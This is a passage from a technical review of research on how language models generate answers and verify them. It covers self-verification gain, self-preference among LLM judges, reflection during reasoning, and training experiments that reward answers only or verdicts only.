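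The account of one strength and one threshold would be refuted if a model reliably produced a wrong answer, rejected that answer when asked about it, and accepted the right one. Under the account, a wrong answer that a model produces must be at least as strong as the right one, so any threshold that accepts the right answer should also accept the wrong one. Testing this requires asking models about their own wrong answers to the invented questions, which the pairings with malaria and the like don't do.

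Accuracy scores alone could not refute the single-memory account, even if they formed a double dissociation. If training raised a wrong answer from 0.7 to 0.95, above the right one, the model would answer wrongly but still accept the right answer. If the threshold for acceptance rose to 0.95 instead, the model would still answer correctly but would reject the right answer when judging it. The argument from double dissociation assumes that both scores depend on a single quantity, but acceptance also depends on the threshold, which is hardly a second memory.

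### Comparing the order of the answers

A more sensitive test compares how a model ranks many candidate answers when generating and when verifying. *RankAlign* (2025) measures the gap by correlating the model's generation and verification scores across the candidates. If both scores come from the same underlying strength, the rankings should agree.

A language model can recognize a correct answer that it is very unlikely to write. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions from three open models. It ranked the answers by the model's probability of writing them and, separately, by its probability of replying "True" when asked whether they were correct. The second ranking was more accurate for every model and every type of question. One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that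 of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B wrote "BMW" with probability 0.76 and "Volvo Buses" with probability close to zero. When judging the answers, it replied "True" with probability 0.98 for "Volvo Buses" and 0.94 for "BMW".

With a threshold of 0.5, the model accepts both answers, as the single-strength account requires when a model produces a wrong answer and accepts the right one. But the model ranks the two answers in opposite orders when writing and when judging. A single strength per answer cannot explain this if the probability of writing an answer measures its strength.

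It probably doesn't measure it well. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, point out that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" can be equally correct, yet a model will write the common phrase far more often. Correct answers compete for probability when a model writes, whereas a judge can accept them all. They derive how the two jobs should relate if the same beliefs lie behind both:

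p_V / (1 − p_V) = (p_G / p_G′) · r

Here p_V is the probability the judge assigns to an answer being correct, p_G is the probability that the model writes that answer when asked for a correct one, and p_G′ is the probability that it writes the same answer when asked for an incorrect one. The factor r compares how readily the model uses the phrase in the two situations, and is close to 1 if the phrase's commonness affects both equally.

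Suppose a model is 90% sure that "Volvo Buses" is right, but would choose those words only 1% of the time even if it were certain. It writes them with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. Suppose it would also choose them 1% of the time if it believed them wrong and was asked for a wrong answer. Then p_G′, the probability of writing them when asked for a wrong answer, is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The ratio of the two probabilities is 9, which matches the model's odds of 0.9 to 0.1 that the answer is right. So the same beliefs can give a model a very low probability of writing an answer and a high probability of accepting it.

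This weakens the evidence from *Inside-Out* against a single memory, and may also weaken a more striking result from the same experiments. For about 7% of questions, none of the 1,000 samples was right, yet a probe on the model's hidden states ranked the right answer above every wrong one. A disagreement in ranking would count against shared beliefs only if it remained after correcting for frequency. That correction is approximate because, as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge, real models lack fully consistent beliefs and have had little training in giving wrong answers on request.

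Reversed questions are harder for the single-strength account to explain. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, asking about each fact in the order of the source text and in reverse. For a sentence stating that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, the direct question asks for the club and the reversed question asks for the band. Among facts that GPT-5 could complete from the preceding Wikipedia text, it correctly answered 82.9% of the direct questions and 74% of the reversed ones. Nearly all the other models also did worse on reversed questions. On multiple-choice versions, though, reversed questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four.

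Reversing a question hurts recall but not recognition, which suggests that it does more than weaken the right answer. Some of the effect may come from easier wrong options, since one version offers clubs and the other bands. But the direction of training may also explain it. When "Oasis" is listed as an option, the model can go from the band to the club, as it learned to do. When it has to produce the band, it can start only from the club. If this explanation is right, recognition and recall can use the same stored fact, but each fact needs at least two strengths, one for each direction, and a judge can use a direction that a model producing the answer cannot.

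## Thirty-seven models judging their own and each other's answers

In the tests with invented facts, the experimenters supplied the false statements. A model that filters its own output must instead catch the errors it tends to make, which may be the hardest for it to detect. Lu and colleagues measured how much this matters by having models judge their own answers, answers from closely related models, and answers from unrelated models.

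### The models and the problems

The 37 models have between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters and belong to seven families. Qwen2.5-Base, Qwen3-Base and Llama3-Base are base models, which have only learned to predict text. Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Llama3 and DeepSeek have also had post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and, for Qwen3 and DeepSeek, to reason at length before answering. Lu and colleagues treat a base model and its post-trained version as separate families. The company DeepSeek made its models by further training Qwen models on solutions from its much larger R1 model, so some pairs that count as unrelated derive from the same model.

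Six of the nine benchmarks cover school and competition mathematics, common sense, general knowledge and graduate-level science. The other three are program-generated puzzles: Sudoku grids, products of 4×4 matrices, and 3SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. Each judge read a problem and a candidate answer, reasoned in writing, and ended with a verdict of correct or incorrect. The prompt described the judge as a teacher marking a student's answer, even when the answer was the judge's own, so any leniency towards its own work can't come from a label saying the answer was its own.

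### From resampling to verifier gain

Verifier gain comes from a simple procedure called rejection sampling. The solver writes an answer, the judge accepts or rejects it, and after each rejection the solver tries again. Let a be the solver's accuracy, t the judge's true acceptance rate and f its false acceptance rate. On any one attempt,

P(right and accepted) = a·t

P(wrong and accepted) = (1 − a)·f

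The procedure stops at the first acceptance. The chance that the final answer is right is therefore the share of acceptances that go to right answers, which is the judge's precision:

precision = a·t / [a·t + (1 − a)·f]

Subtracting the solver's own accuracy gives

verifier gain = a(1 − a)(t − f) / [a·t + (1 − a)·f]

The gain depends on how much more readily the judge accepts right answers than wrong ones, but also on how many wrong answers there are to remove. It can never exceed 1 − a. The judge's accuracy, a·t + (1 − a)(1 − f), can hide both effects. The table sets the earlier example of a judge beside a made-up judge of a stronger solver:

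| | Weaker solver | Stronger solver |
|---|---|---|
| Solver accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Right answers accepted | 90% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 50% | 80% |
| Judge accuracy | 74% | 90% |
| Precision | 73% | 91.7% |
| Verifier gain | 13 points | 1.7 points |

The stronger solver's judge is right 90% of the time, which is no better than accepting every answer this solver writes, and it accepts four in five of the wrong answers. Some of the fall in gain is unavoidable because the stronger solver makes fewer errors. Even the judge from the first column, which accepts 90% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, would gain only 4.2 points by filtering this solver's answers. The further drop from 4.2 to 1.7 points comes from the stronger solver's judge being worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

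The derivation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. That is reasonable for repeated attempts at one problem, but a benchmark mixes easy and hard problems, so a judge can also raise pooled precision by recognising which problems are easy. Resampling cannot reproduce that part of the gain if the solver never answers the hard problems correctly.

Lu and colleagues compared the formula with resampling for 144 pairs of solver and judge, allowing up to ten attempts per problem. Verifier gain predicted the measured improvement, and did so much better with ten attempts than with three. Verifier gain is therefore a sensible way to rank pairs, though it can overstate the improvement.

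### The smallest gains come from judging one's own answers

Among the 21 post-trained models, self-verification gave the smallest gains and judging other families' answers gave the largest. Better solvers judged more accurately, but they did not gain more from judging their own answers. They also had higher false acceptance rates for their own answers and their family's, and slightly lower rates for other families' answers.

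Lu and colleagues then used a separate model that turns text into vectors to measure how similar each solver's solutions were to the judge's. Judges accepted more wrong answers when the solver's solutions were more similar to their own. The gain also fell as similarity rose when the solver and judge came from different families, but gains within families were too small to show much of a trend. A different measure of similarity, based on the probability the judge assigned to the solver's text, gave broadly the same results.

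Lu and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards solutions that resemble the judge's own reasoning. But a judge that simply solves each problem again, like the latent solver described earlier, would produce the same pattern without this bias. Such a judge uses the same ability in the same way whichever model it judges, but it gains nothing from judging its own work if it repeats its mistakes, while it can gain a lot from judging a model whose mistakes are unrelated to its own.

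The advantage of judging other models' answers is therefore weak evidence that models have a separate ability to judge. It is also weak evidence that they favour their own answers, unless an experiment can separate who wrote an answer, how it is written, and whether the judge would have made the same mistake, since these normally go together.

### Authorship, style and shared mistakes

Shared mistakes appear to strongly affect how models judge answers. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected wrong answers to questions about medical images from six models that read both images and text. Each model then judged all the wrong answers without being told their source. All six were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, even after a statistical correction for how lenient each judge was and how plausible each model's errors were. The odds of acceptance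 were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher. At those odds, a judge that accepts 60% of other models' errors would accept between 78% and 93% of its own.

When the models answered the questions again without seeing the earlier answer, they repeated the same or a compatible error 79% of the time. That fits re-solving well, although Jin and colleagues do not claim to have identified the mechanism. The judges also favoured their own correct answers, but on average the preference was 7 points stronger for wrong ones. The difference was 10 to 26 points for three of the six models and near zero or negative for the other three.

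*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges favour their own answers. It takes cases where a judge had to choose between its own inferior answer and a better one, then replaces the judge's answer with an equally unsuccessful one from another model. If the judge prefers the substitute just as often, it is confused about the question rather than favouring itself. Such confusion accounted for about 90% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured.

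The remainder was concentrated in certain models and tasks. On the general-knowledge questions of the MMLU benchmark, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average 62% probability of being the better response, compared with about 43% for substitutes. This 19-point excess comes from only 50 questions. Roytburg and colleagues report consistent results when they used only substitutes with the same wrong answer as the judge's. Shared mistakes alone would not predict that, so how the answer was argued or worded probably contributed.

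Wording partly explains self-preference. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced it, but it came back when they removed more of the stylistic differences between the two answers. Style therefore doesn't fully explain self-preference, and models may also favour their own answers for their content.

To remove style entirely, Chae, Kim and colleagues (*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, 2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, choose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200. All the choices were worded the same way, so no model could recognise its own phrasing. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection about half the time, compared with one time in ten by guessing.

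The models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 without knowing who had made them. After correcting for the quality of each selection and the strictness of each judge, and excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same score, Chae and colleagues found a self-preference of 0.003 points, effectively zero. When the selections were labeled, those marked "your own selection" averaged about 4.9 and those marked as another language model's averaged 4.5, regardless of who had really made them. Authorship thus affected scores without any cues from style, but only when the prompt stated an author. The task has no right answers, so it can't show how labels affect the detection of errors.

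With ordinary text, labeling answers with the names of the models that wrote them seems to add little to self-preference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how models ranked their own answers to medical questions with how outside judges ranked them. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the outside judges did, including a Qwen model whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Hiding the names removed only about 8% of the bias. Models gave a similar advantage to answers from related models, which fits a preference for familiar text better than self-recognition.

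Even an ideal judge would show some of this pattern. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, model what happens when a language model that already leans towards some answers receives a suggestion. For any two candidate answers,

log-odds afterwards = w × log-odds beforehand + effect of the suggestion

A reasoner that updates its beliefs consistently has w = 1. If it already thought a particular wrong answer was likely, it should find that answer more credible than an equally wrong one it had never considered. In arithmetic tests, w was between 0.20 and 0.65, so the models relied on their earlier leanings less than a consistent reasoner would. These tests measured which answer the models gave next, not their verdicts, but they are still a reason to be careful about calling it "bias" when a model accepts its own errors more often. This can be the ordinary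 result of having one set of beliefs, which we would expect if the same ability were used to produce and judge answers.

### Better answers and smaller gains

Reasoning post-training seems at first to make models better at solving problems but not at checking their own answers. Lu and colleagues compared the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 base models with their post-trained versions, whose training included GRPO. Solving accuracy rose by an average of 8.2 points for Qwen2.5 and 35.4 points for Qwen3. In both families, self-verification gain fell and the judges accepted more of their own wrong answers, although they also rejected fewer right ones.

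However, verifier gain is a poor measure of a change in judging because it also depends on the solver's accuracy. If a judge always accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, the gain falls from 14.5 points to 9.4 when the solver's accuracy rises from 40% to 75%.

The higher false acceptance rate has a similar explanation. Training removes the errors that are easiest to fix, and the remaining ones are probably harder for the model to detect. The false acceptance rate can then rise even if the judge hasn't become worse at detecting any particular error. The data may also exclude some detectable errors. Lu and colleagues limited outputs to 8,192 tokens and discarded those without a final answer in the required format, which would exclude responses in which a model kept revising its answer until it reached the limit.

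The same training made the models better judges of other families' answers, particularly in Qwen3, so it did not damage judging in general. To show a dissociation between generation and judging, one would compare a judge's performance on a fixed set of answers before and after training. The results on other families' answers provide that comparison, and they show improvement in both generation and judging.

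### When a larger model gains more

*Mind the Gap*, an earlier paper by Song and colleagues, seems to contradict these findings. It found that larger models, and those with more training data, had more to gain from their own judgments. Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each problem from base models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, and had each model judge each of its own answers once.

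The gap that grew was the relative gap, which divides the improvement from filtering by the improvement still possible on each problem, then averages over problems. The results for Qwen-2 on grade-school mathematics show how much this choice of measure matters. In this test, the model scored each answer out of 10, and the filter kept answers that scored at least 8.

| Model size | Solving accuracy | Gap | Relative gap |
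|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.2% | 0.6 points | 1.6% |
| 1.5 billion | 48.8% | 2.8 points | 10.0% |
| 7 billion | 76.4% | 2.0 points | 13.7% |
| 72 billion | 81.7% | 2.1 points | 14.3% |

The largest model removed a bigger share of its errors than the 1.5-billion-parameter model did, but it gained fewer points because it had fewer errors to remove. Across all families, Song and colleagues found that the relative gap grew roughly linearly with the logarithm of training computation, while the plain gap showed no clear trend. When they varied the solver and the judge separately, a stronger judge increased the gap and a stronger solver reduced it. In self-verification the same model is both solver and judge, so both change together and their effects can cancel.

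Lu and colleagues instead attribute the conflicting results to the earlier work's use of older model families. Their own data also show larger self-verification gains for Llama3 and Qwen2.5 than for Qwen3 and DeepSeek. Both explanations may be right. Verifier gain is measured in points, so it resembles the quantity for which Song and colleagues found no trend. Post-training also seems to disrupt the relationship. When Song and colleagues repeated part of their study using post-trained models, the relative gap grew steadily in the three Llama-2 models but not in Qwen-1.5 or Qwen-2.5.

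### Checks made while writing

Lu and colleagues explain the newest models' results by saying that these models have already checked their work while answering. Qwen3 and DeepSeek often stop partway through a solution to reconsider a step, so judging the finished answer separately may catch few remaining errors.

A small gain would then not show whether the model can judge. Suppose a model's first drafts are right 60% of the time. It judges each draft as it writes, accepts 90% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones, and starts again after each rejection. Its finished answers are then right 73% of the time. If an experimenter asks the model to judge these answers and it judges them exactly as before, it accepts them all. The measured gain is zero, although the model's judgment had already raised its accuracy by 13 points.

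To test the idea, Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for 17 words and phrases such as "let me check", "reconsider" and "wait". At least one appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama3 and Qwen2.5. The difference is large, but the four families also differ in many other ways. Keywords are also an unreliable sign of checking. The count could include a solution to a word problem about a clerk's mistake, and it would miss a model that substitutes its solution back into the equation without comment. Even when a model does check its work, the check may not change anything.

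*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what such checks achieve. The researchers found every point where eight reasoning models reached a possible final answer to a mathematics problem, then compared each answer with the next. More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and mostly under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer took up 17–48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. If first answers were wrong 30% of the time, even a 3.5-point gain would mean correcting only about one error in nine.

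Checking intermediate steps could help more. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 classify the steps in solutions from four reasoning models, and found that 85–95% of rechecks merely confirmed an earlier result. Even so, if each solution had ten rechecks, each with a 5% chance of correcting something, about 40% of solutions would contain a correction. But when they suppressed rechecks that past experience suggested were unnecessary, the models used up to 20% fewer tokens without losing accuracy.

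These results weaken the spontaneous-checking explanation but don't refute it. If most steps are right, most checks should confirm them. But the checks after a first answer recover only a few points, so they alone cannot have removed a large verifier gain. A more direct test would stop a reasoning model at its first answer and measure verifier gain there. If the gain stayed small, the likelier explanation would be that the model repeats its mistakes when it checks, whether or not it is prompted to.

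A model's failure to correct itself spontaneously is just as hard to interpret. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the identical errors when they came from outside. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) puts this blind spot at an average of 64.5% across fourteen open models, and adding the word "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%. Because the errors were identical, neither style nor difficulty can explain the difference. The models could evidently correct many of these errors but did not try to when continuing their own text.

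### Tasks with a check of their own

Self-verification gave small gains on all nine benchmarks. Lu and colleagues found larger gains in mathematics, Sudoku and 3SAT than in general knowledge, science and common sense. Their explanation is that a judge can check a completed Sudoku without knowing how to solve one, whereas judging a fact requires much the same knowledge as recalling it. They also count matrix multiplication among the tasks with no shortcut for checking.

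The theoretical difference between finding and checking matters less at the problem sizes they used. Their 3SAT problems have at most eight conditions, and a random guess satisfies a condition with three different variables seven times out of eight. Guessing would therefore solve even an eight-condition problem about a third of the time. Matrix products have a checking shortcut, Freivalds' algorithm, which multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random vector and compares the results. But it saves little work for 4×4 matrices, and it helps only if the model uses it.

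A simple check helps only if the model can carry it out. Song and colleagues tested small Sudoku puzzles on a 4×4 grid. Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters solved 8.8% of them, and filtering its answers by its own verdicts added 17 percentage points. The 7-billion version solved 2.1% and, like most other models, gained nothing. On trivia, the 72-billion model answered 41% of questions correctly but gained less than one point. The large model rarely solved the Sudoku puzzles but could evidently recognise many correct solutions, which is some of the better evidence here that judging is more than a second attempt at answering.

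A check can also help by narrowing the question. When a model solved the whole problem again, it mostly repeated its error. Jin and colleagues instead asked the model to inspect only the visual detail that separated its accepted answer from an alternative, without telling it which answer was which. This check exposed 24% of the wrongly accepted answers but also overturned 12% of the rightly accepted ones.

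Yet a model may judge an answer correctly and then ignore its own verdict. Kawada and Kellis measured separately how often models produced a right answer, judged a suggested answer correctly, and adopted the suggestion. On logical constraints, models adopted 93–100% of the suggestions that they had correctly rejected when asked for a verdict. Correctly rejecting a suggestion made the most difference to whether models later used it where checking took the least work. Better judging therefore need not produce better answers, even when the same weights do both. Some developers now train verification directly for this sort of reason. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) notes that even advanced reasoning models often struggle to assess their own solutions without an answer key.

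## Training a model only to answer, or only to judge

Lu and colleagues tested models that developers had already trained, often for several purposes at once. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead rewarded one copy of a model only for right answers and another only for right verdicts, then tested both copies on both tasks. They concluded that learning to judge also improved answering, but not the reverse.

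### Two rewards for the same model

The models were Qwen2.5-Instruct with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Every copy trained for 1,000 steps with GRPO on the same set of about 17,000 math problems. Each step used 128 prompts, with eight outputs sampled per prompt.

The answer-only copy was given problems and earned a reward when its final answer matched the answer key. The judge-only copy also began each step by answering problems, eight times each, but it earned no reward for these answers. The training program used the key to label each answer correct or incorrect, then selected 128 and showed each one to the model with its problem. The model reasoned, gave a verdict, and earned a reward if the verdict matched the label. The answers it judged always came from its current weights.

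Chen and colleagues removed malformed answers, very long ones and those without a single final answer. They also removed every problem the model got wrong all eight times, which they considered too hard to teach it much. From the rest, they selected equal numbers of right and wrong answers, spread over many different problems. Without this balance, a model that solves 20% of its problems could earn 80% of the possible reward by rejecting every answer.

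### Equal accuracy, unequal length

The table gives average results on six sets of mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each problem.

| Model | Accuracy, answer-only | Accuracy, judge-only | Tokens, answer-only | Tokens, judge-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

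The judge-only copies never earned a reward for solving a problem, yet they solved about as many as the answer-only copies. At 7 billion parameters, the judge-only copy used about a quarter as many tokens as the answer-only copy. Results on individual test sets varied more. On the 2025 AIME, a competition with only 30 problems, the answer-only 7B copy scored 18.1% and the judge-only copy 11.7%. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the judge-only copy was ahead, with 74.7% to the answer-only copy's 70.9%.

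The table doesn't include scores for the untrained models, so a tie between two copies could mean that both learned a great deal or that neither did. Training curves for the 1.5B model do show its solving accuracy rising under judge-only training. Another comparison suggests that the answer-only copy was not hard to match. When each 1.5B copy answered every problem 32 times and only the most common answer counted, average accuracy on four test sets was 23.1% for the untrained model, 23.4% after answer-only training and 25.1% after judge-only training. Voting may understate the gain from answer-only training, since making a correct answer more frequent doesn't raise the score if it was already the most common.

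*VeriThinker* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives an outside figure for the untrained 7B model, which scored 78.6% on MATH500 and used 635 tokens per answer. Both trained copies scored lower, though differences in prompts and marking could account for the gap. On the same problems, the judge-only copy used 783 tokens per answer and the answer-only copy used 2,437. Chen and colleagues attribute the shorter solutions to a better sense of when a check is needed. The outside figure suggests more simply that answer-only training made the solutions much longer, while judge-only training left their length roughly unchanged.

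### Judging before and after

To compare the copies as judges, Chen and colleagues had them all assess the same solutions, written by a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Model | Before training | After answer-only | After judge-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

In the largest model, answer-only training raised judging accuracy by 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 points from judge-only training. The claim that transfer is one-way is therefore well supported only in the two smaller models, and three sizes are too few to tell whether the gap would stay this small in larger ones.

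The smallest model's 16.7-point gain is also hard to interpret. The model started below the 50% expected from random guessing, so it was either failing to give readable verdicts or heavily favouring the wrong one. Training on balanced examples could correct either fault without making the model better at finding errors. The table reports only overall accuracy, which doesn't distinguish a better judge from one that has become more or less lenient.

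The separate evidence on self-judging comes only from curves for the 1.5B model. That model's accuracy at judging its own answers stayed roughly flat during answer-only training and rose during judge-only training. As with the 37 models, the errors it must detect change as its answers change. The table avoids this problem by keeping the solutions fixed, which is a reason to take its 7B row seriously.

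These results may not require two separate abilities. At 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the judge-only copy was better at both solving and judging, as it would be if both depended on one ability and judge-only training had raised it further. The 3B model's answer-only copy is harder to explain this way, because its judging fell by 4.6 points. If the same training raised its solving, a single ability could not explain both changes. However, the 3B model's untrained solving score is missing, so we can't tell whether its solving improved, and a change in the model's habits when giving verdicts could also have lowered its judging score.

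### Recovering from planted errors

Judge-only training might also affect the spontaneous checks a model makes while writing. Chen and colleagues tested this on 1,545 problems. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite the untrained 7B model's reasoning into openings of various lengths with planted mistakes, and each model had to continue from there. The judge-only model reached the right answer clearly more often than the others, while the answer-only model did only slightly better than the untrained one.

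This is probably the paper's best evidence that learning to judge changes how a model solves problems. But it doesn't isolate error detection, because a model must also finish the problem to succeed, and it can do that by ignoring the opening and starting again. Giving the same models undamaged versions of the openings would show how much of the advantage comes from catching the mistake.

A second test measured whether the verdicts were useful. The 1.5B copies sampled several answers to each problem, judged each one, and combined the verdicts with a majority vote. Compared with voting alone, adding the verdicts changed average accuracy on four test sets by −0.9 points for the untrained model, −0.8 for the answer-only copy and +1.5 for the judge-only copy. The last figure includes a 3.4-point gain on the 2025 AIME, which amounts to one problem out of 30.

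### Practising solutions on the way to a verdict

The judge-only copy received no reward for solving problems, but training may still have reinforced its problem-solving. It could reason before each verdict, and GRPO raises the probability of every token in a rewarded output, including any solution written as part of that reasoning.

The form of the prompt makes this likely. In the paper's notation, the judge receives the problem and the final answer, but not the reasoning that led to it. The judge can sometimes check the answer by substituting it back into the problem, but often the obvious method is to solve the problem again.

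A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows what the reward would then teach. Suppose that the judge is a latent solver, as described earlier, with a chance c of solving the problem correctly. Let s be the chance that a wrong solution happens to match a wrong candidate. Its verdict is then correct with probability c for a right candidate and 1 − (1 − c)s for a wrong one, so with equal numbers of each the average reward is

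½ [ 1 + c − (1 − c)s ]

If s is 0.2, raising c from 25% to 50% raises the average reward from 0.55 to 0.70, so a judge of this kind can earn more by getting better at solving. For right candidates, the reward is the same as in answer-only training. If two of eight attempts reach the right answer, those two earn a reward and the other six don't, whether the model is answering the problem or judging a right answer to it. Wrong candidates add a penalty for repeating a mistake the model is known to make.

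The filtering may help too. The answer-only copy learns nothing from a problem when all eight of its answers are wrong, which happens about 43% of the time with a problem it solves one time in ten. For the judge-only copy, the filtering had already replaced such problems with others to fill the 128 places. The judge-only copy may therefore have had more useful practice per step, although this required sampling an extra round of answers.

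Two changes to the experiment would help settle the matter. The first is to give the answer-only copy the same selection of problems. The second, more important change is to have the judge-only copy give its verdict immediately, without written reasoning, and then compare its problem-solving with the untrained model's. If problem-solving still improved, written practice could not be the cause. If it didn't, the result would be less clear, because a one-word verdict also leaves much less text to train on.

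### VeriThinker: verdicts with no reasoning

Chen, Ma and colleagues came close to running the second of these tests, but their aim was to shorten the output of reasoning models, which often recheck steps that are already right. They collected about 340,000 pairs of a problem and a short worked solution written by a small Qwen model. Each correct solution came with a fixed sentence of approval, "Yes, I'm sure that every step is absolutely correct", and each wrong one with a fixed sentence about possible mistakes.

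VeriThinker trains a model to imitate these sentences. The training makes the given sentence more likely after the given solution, without sampling or rewards. It changes only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the frozen model. Since the sentences never vary, each example teaches a single yes-or-no decision, and the model never writes its own solution during training.

On three sets of mathematics problems, the average accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B rose from 62.3% to 64.0%, with 30% fewer tokens. The 14-billion-parameter version rose from 71.2% to 74.3% with 34% fewer tokens, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 55.1% to 55.5% with 24% fewer. Learning to give verdicts therefore affected solving even without practice in writing solutions, although it changed the length of solutions much more than the number of problems solved. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the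 model Chen and colleagues used, accuracy on MATH500 rose from 78.6% to 80.2%, a gain of eight problems out of 500.

Chen, Ma and colleagues varied the labels while keeping the prompts the same. Solutions became shorter, with no loss of accuracy, when the researchers replaced the two sentences with "Yes" and "No" or with the meaningless labels "North" and "South". Swapping the two sentences, so that the model learned to approve wrong solutions and reject right ones, had the same benefit. A model trained this way would fail any ordinary test of judging. Random labels did not shorten the solutions. So the effect depends on learning to tell right solutions from wrong ones, and not on what the model then says about them.

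The training also made spontaneous checking more selective. Chen, Ma and colleagues took 50 correct solutions, cut each off just before the first "Wait", and measured how likely the model was to write that word next. VeriThinker training lowered this probability for the correct solutions, but raised it by about 1% when the researchers inserted an error, such as 3×7=27. A model trained to imitate short solutions became less likely to write "Wait" in both cases.

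These results support a real but fairly modest transfer from judging to solving. They also differ from the other experiment on the effect of model size. Chen, Ma and colleagues report that their method does not work well on a 1.5B reasoning model, which tends to lose some of its solving ability during training. In the reward experiment, the 1.5B model seemed to benefit most clearly.

### Repetitions on other models

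*JudgeRLVR* (Duo, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the closest independent test of judge-only training with rewards, and it includes the untrained model for comparison. The researchers used Qwen3-30B-A3B, which they had first trained on worked examples of reasoning. The judge read each candidate solution without the long reasoning that preceded it, and wrote an analysis before giving its verdict. Some candidates came from the model itself and the rest from another model. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems and on five tests in other subjects, such as science and coding.

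| Reward training | Mathematics | Tokens, mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 22,600 | 74.5% |
| Answers only | 76.1% | 23,400 | 73.7% |
| Verdicts only | 75.9% | 22,400 | 77.8% |
| Verdicts and answers mixed, then answers | 79.7% | 16,400 | 75.0% |
| Verdicts, then answers | 79.8% | 14,800 | 78.1% |

Training on verdicts alone raised the mathematics score by 1.9 points, and training on answers alone raised it by 2.1, so the main finding holds in a much larger model. The model trained on verdicts alone wrote solutions about as long as before, so the finding about length was not replicated. The judge could again write out a solution before giving its verdict, so this experiment doesn't rule out practice at solving problems as the cause of the gain either.

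Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Reasoning*, found less transfer from judging to solving. They trained Qwen3-8B to read two solutions to a problem, reason about them, and rate each from 0 to 10. At first the model rated nearly everything highly, but it learned to separate right solutions from wrong ones, even when both solutions in a pair were wrong. Its solving accuracy went from 77% to 78% on the 2024 AIME and from 66% to 68% on the 2025 one, which Garg and colleagues describe as statistically similar. However, Qwen3-8B had already had extensive training in reasoning, and without a copy trained only to answer, it is hard to know how much more its solving could have improved.

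This result and the earlier one, in which a 1.5B model's answers improved while its verdicts did not, do not together establish a double dissociation. Showing that answering and judging are two abilities would require applying both interventions to the same model and using the same tests, but these experiments used different models and different tests.

In coding, models trained only to judge did worse than models trained to answer. In *Critique-Coder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models to write programs, judge them, or do both. The models scored 44.5 on the paper's coding tests after training only on judging, 45.7 after training only on writing, and 47.2 when 20% of the training examples were judging tasks. Ruan and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on judging gets used to analysing programs and becomes worse at producing complete ones. The practice explanation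 would also predict weaker transfer here, because correct programs can look very different, so a judge can't check a program by writing its own and seeing whether the two match.

### Can learning to answer improve judging?

Like the 7B model, which gained 4.4 points, a model in *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) improved at judging after answer-only training. The model, built on Qwen3-4B, was trained with rewards for right answers in mathematics and then judged its own answers to the 2024 AIME. Its judging score rose from 72.9 to 81.2 when it saw only the final answer, and from 91.8 to 93.8 when it saw the full reasoning.

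The higher judging score is poor evidence that learning to answer made the model better at judging, because its answers had also improved, from 56.0% right to 77.7%. If the judging scores are plain accuracy, a judge that accepted every answer would have scored 56.0 before training and 77.7 after it. When the model saw only the final answer, its lead over such a judge shrank from 17 points to less than 4.

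The same experiments include a much larger change in the opposite direction. One copy of the model trained on answers and tasks in five areas at once, with no reward for verdicts. It improved on all nine performance tests, but its average score for judging full reasoning fell from 83.3 to 58.1. On the face of it, a single shared ability cannot explain both changes.

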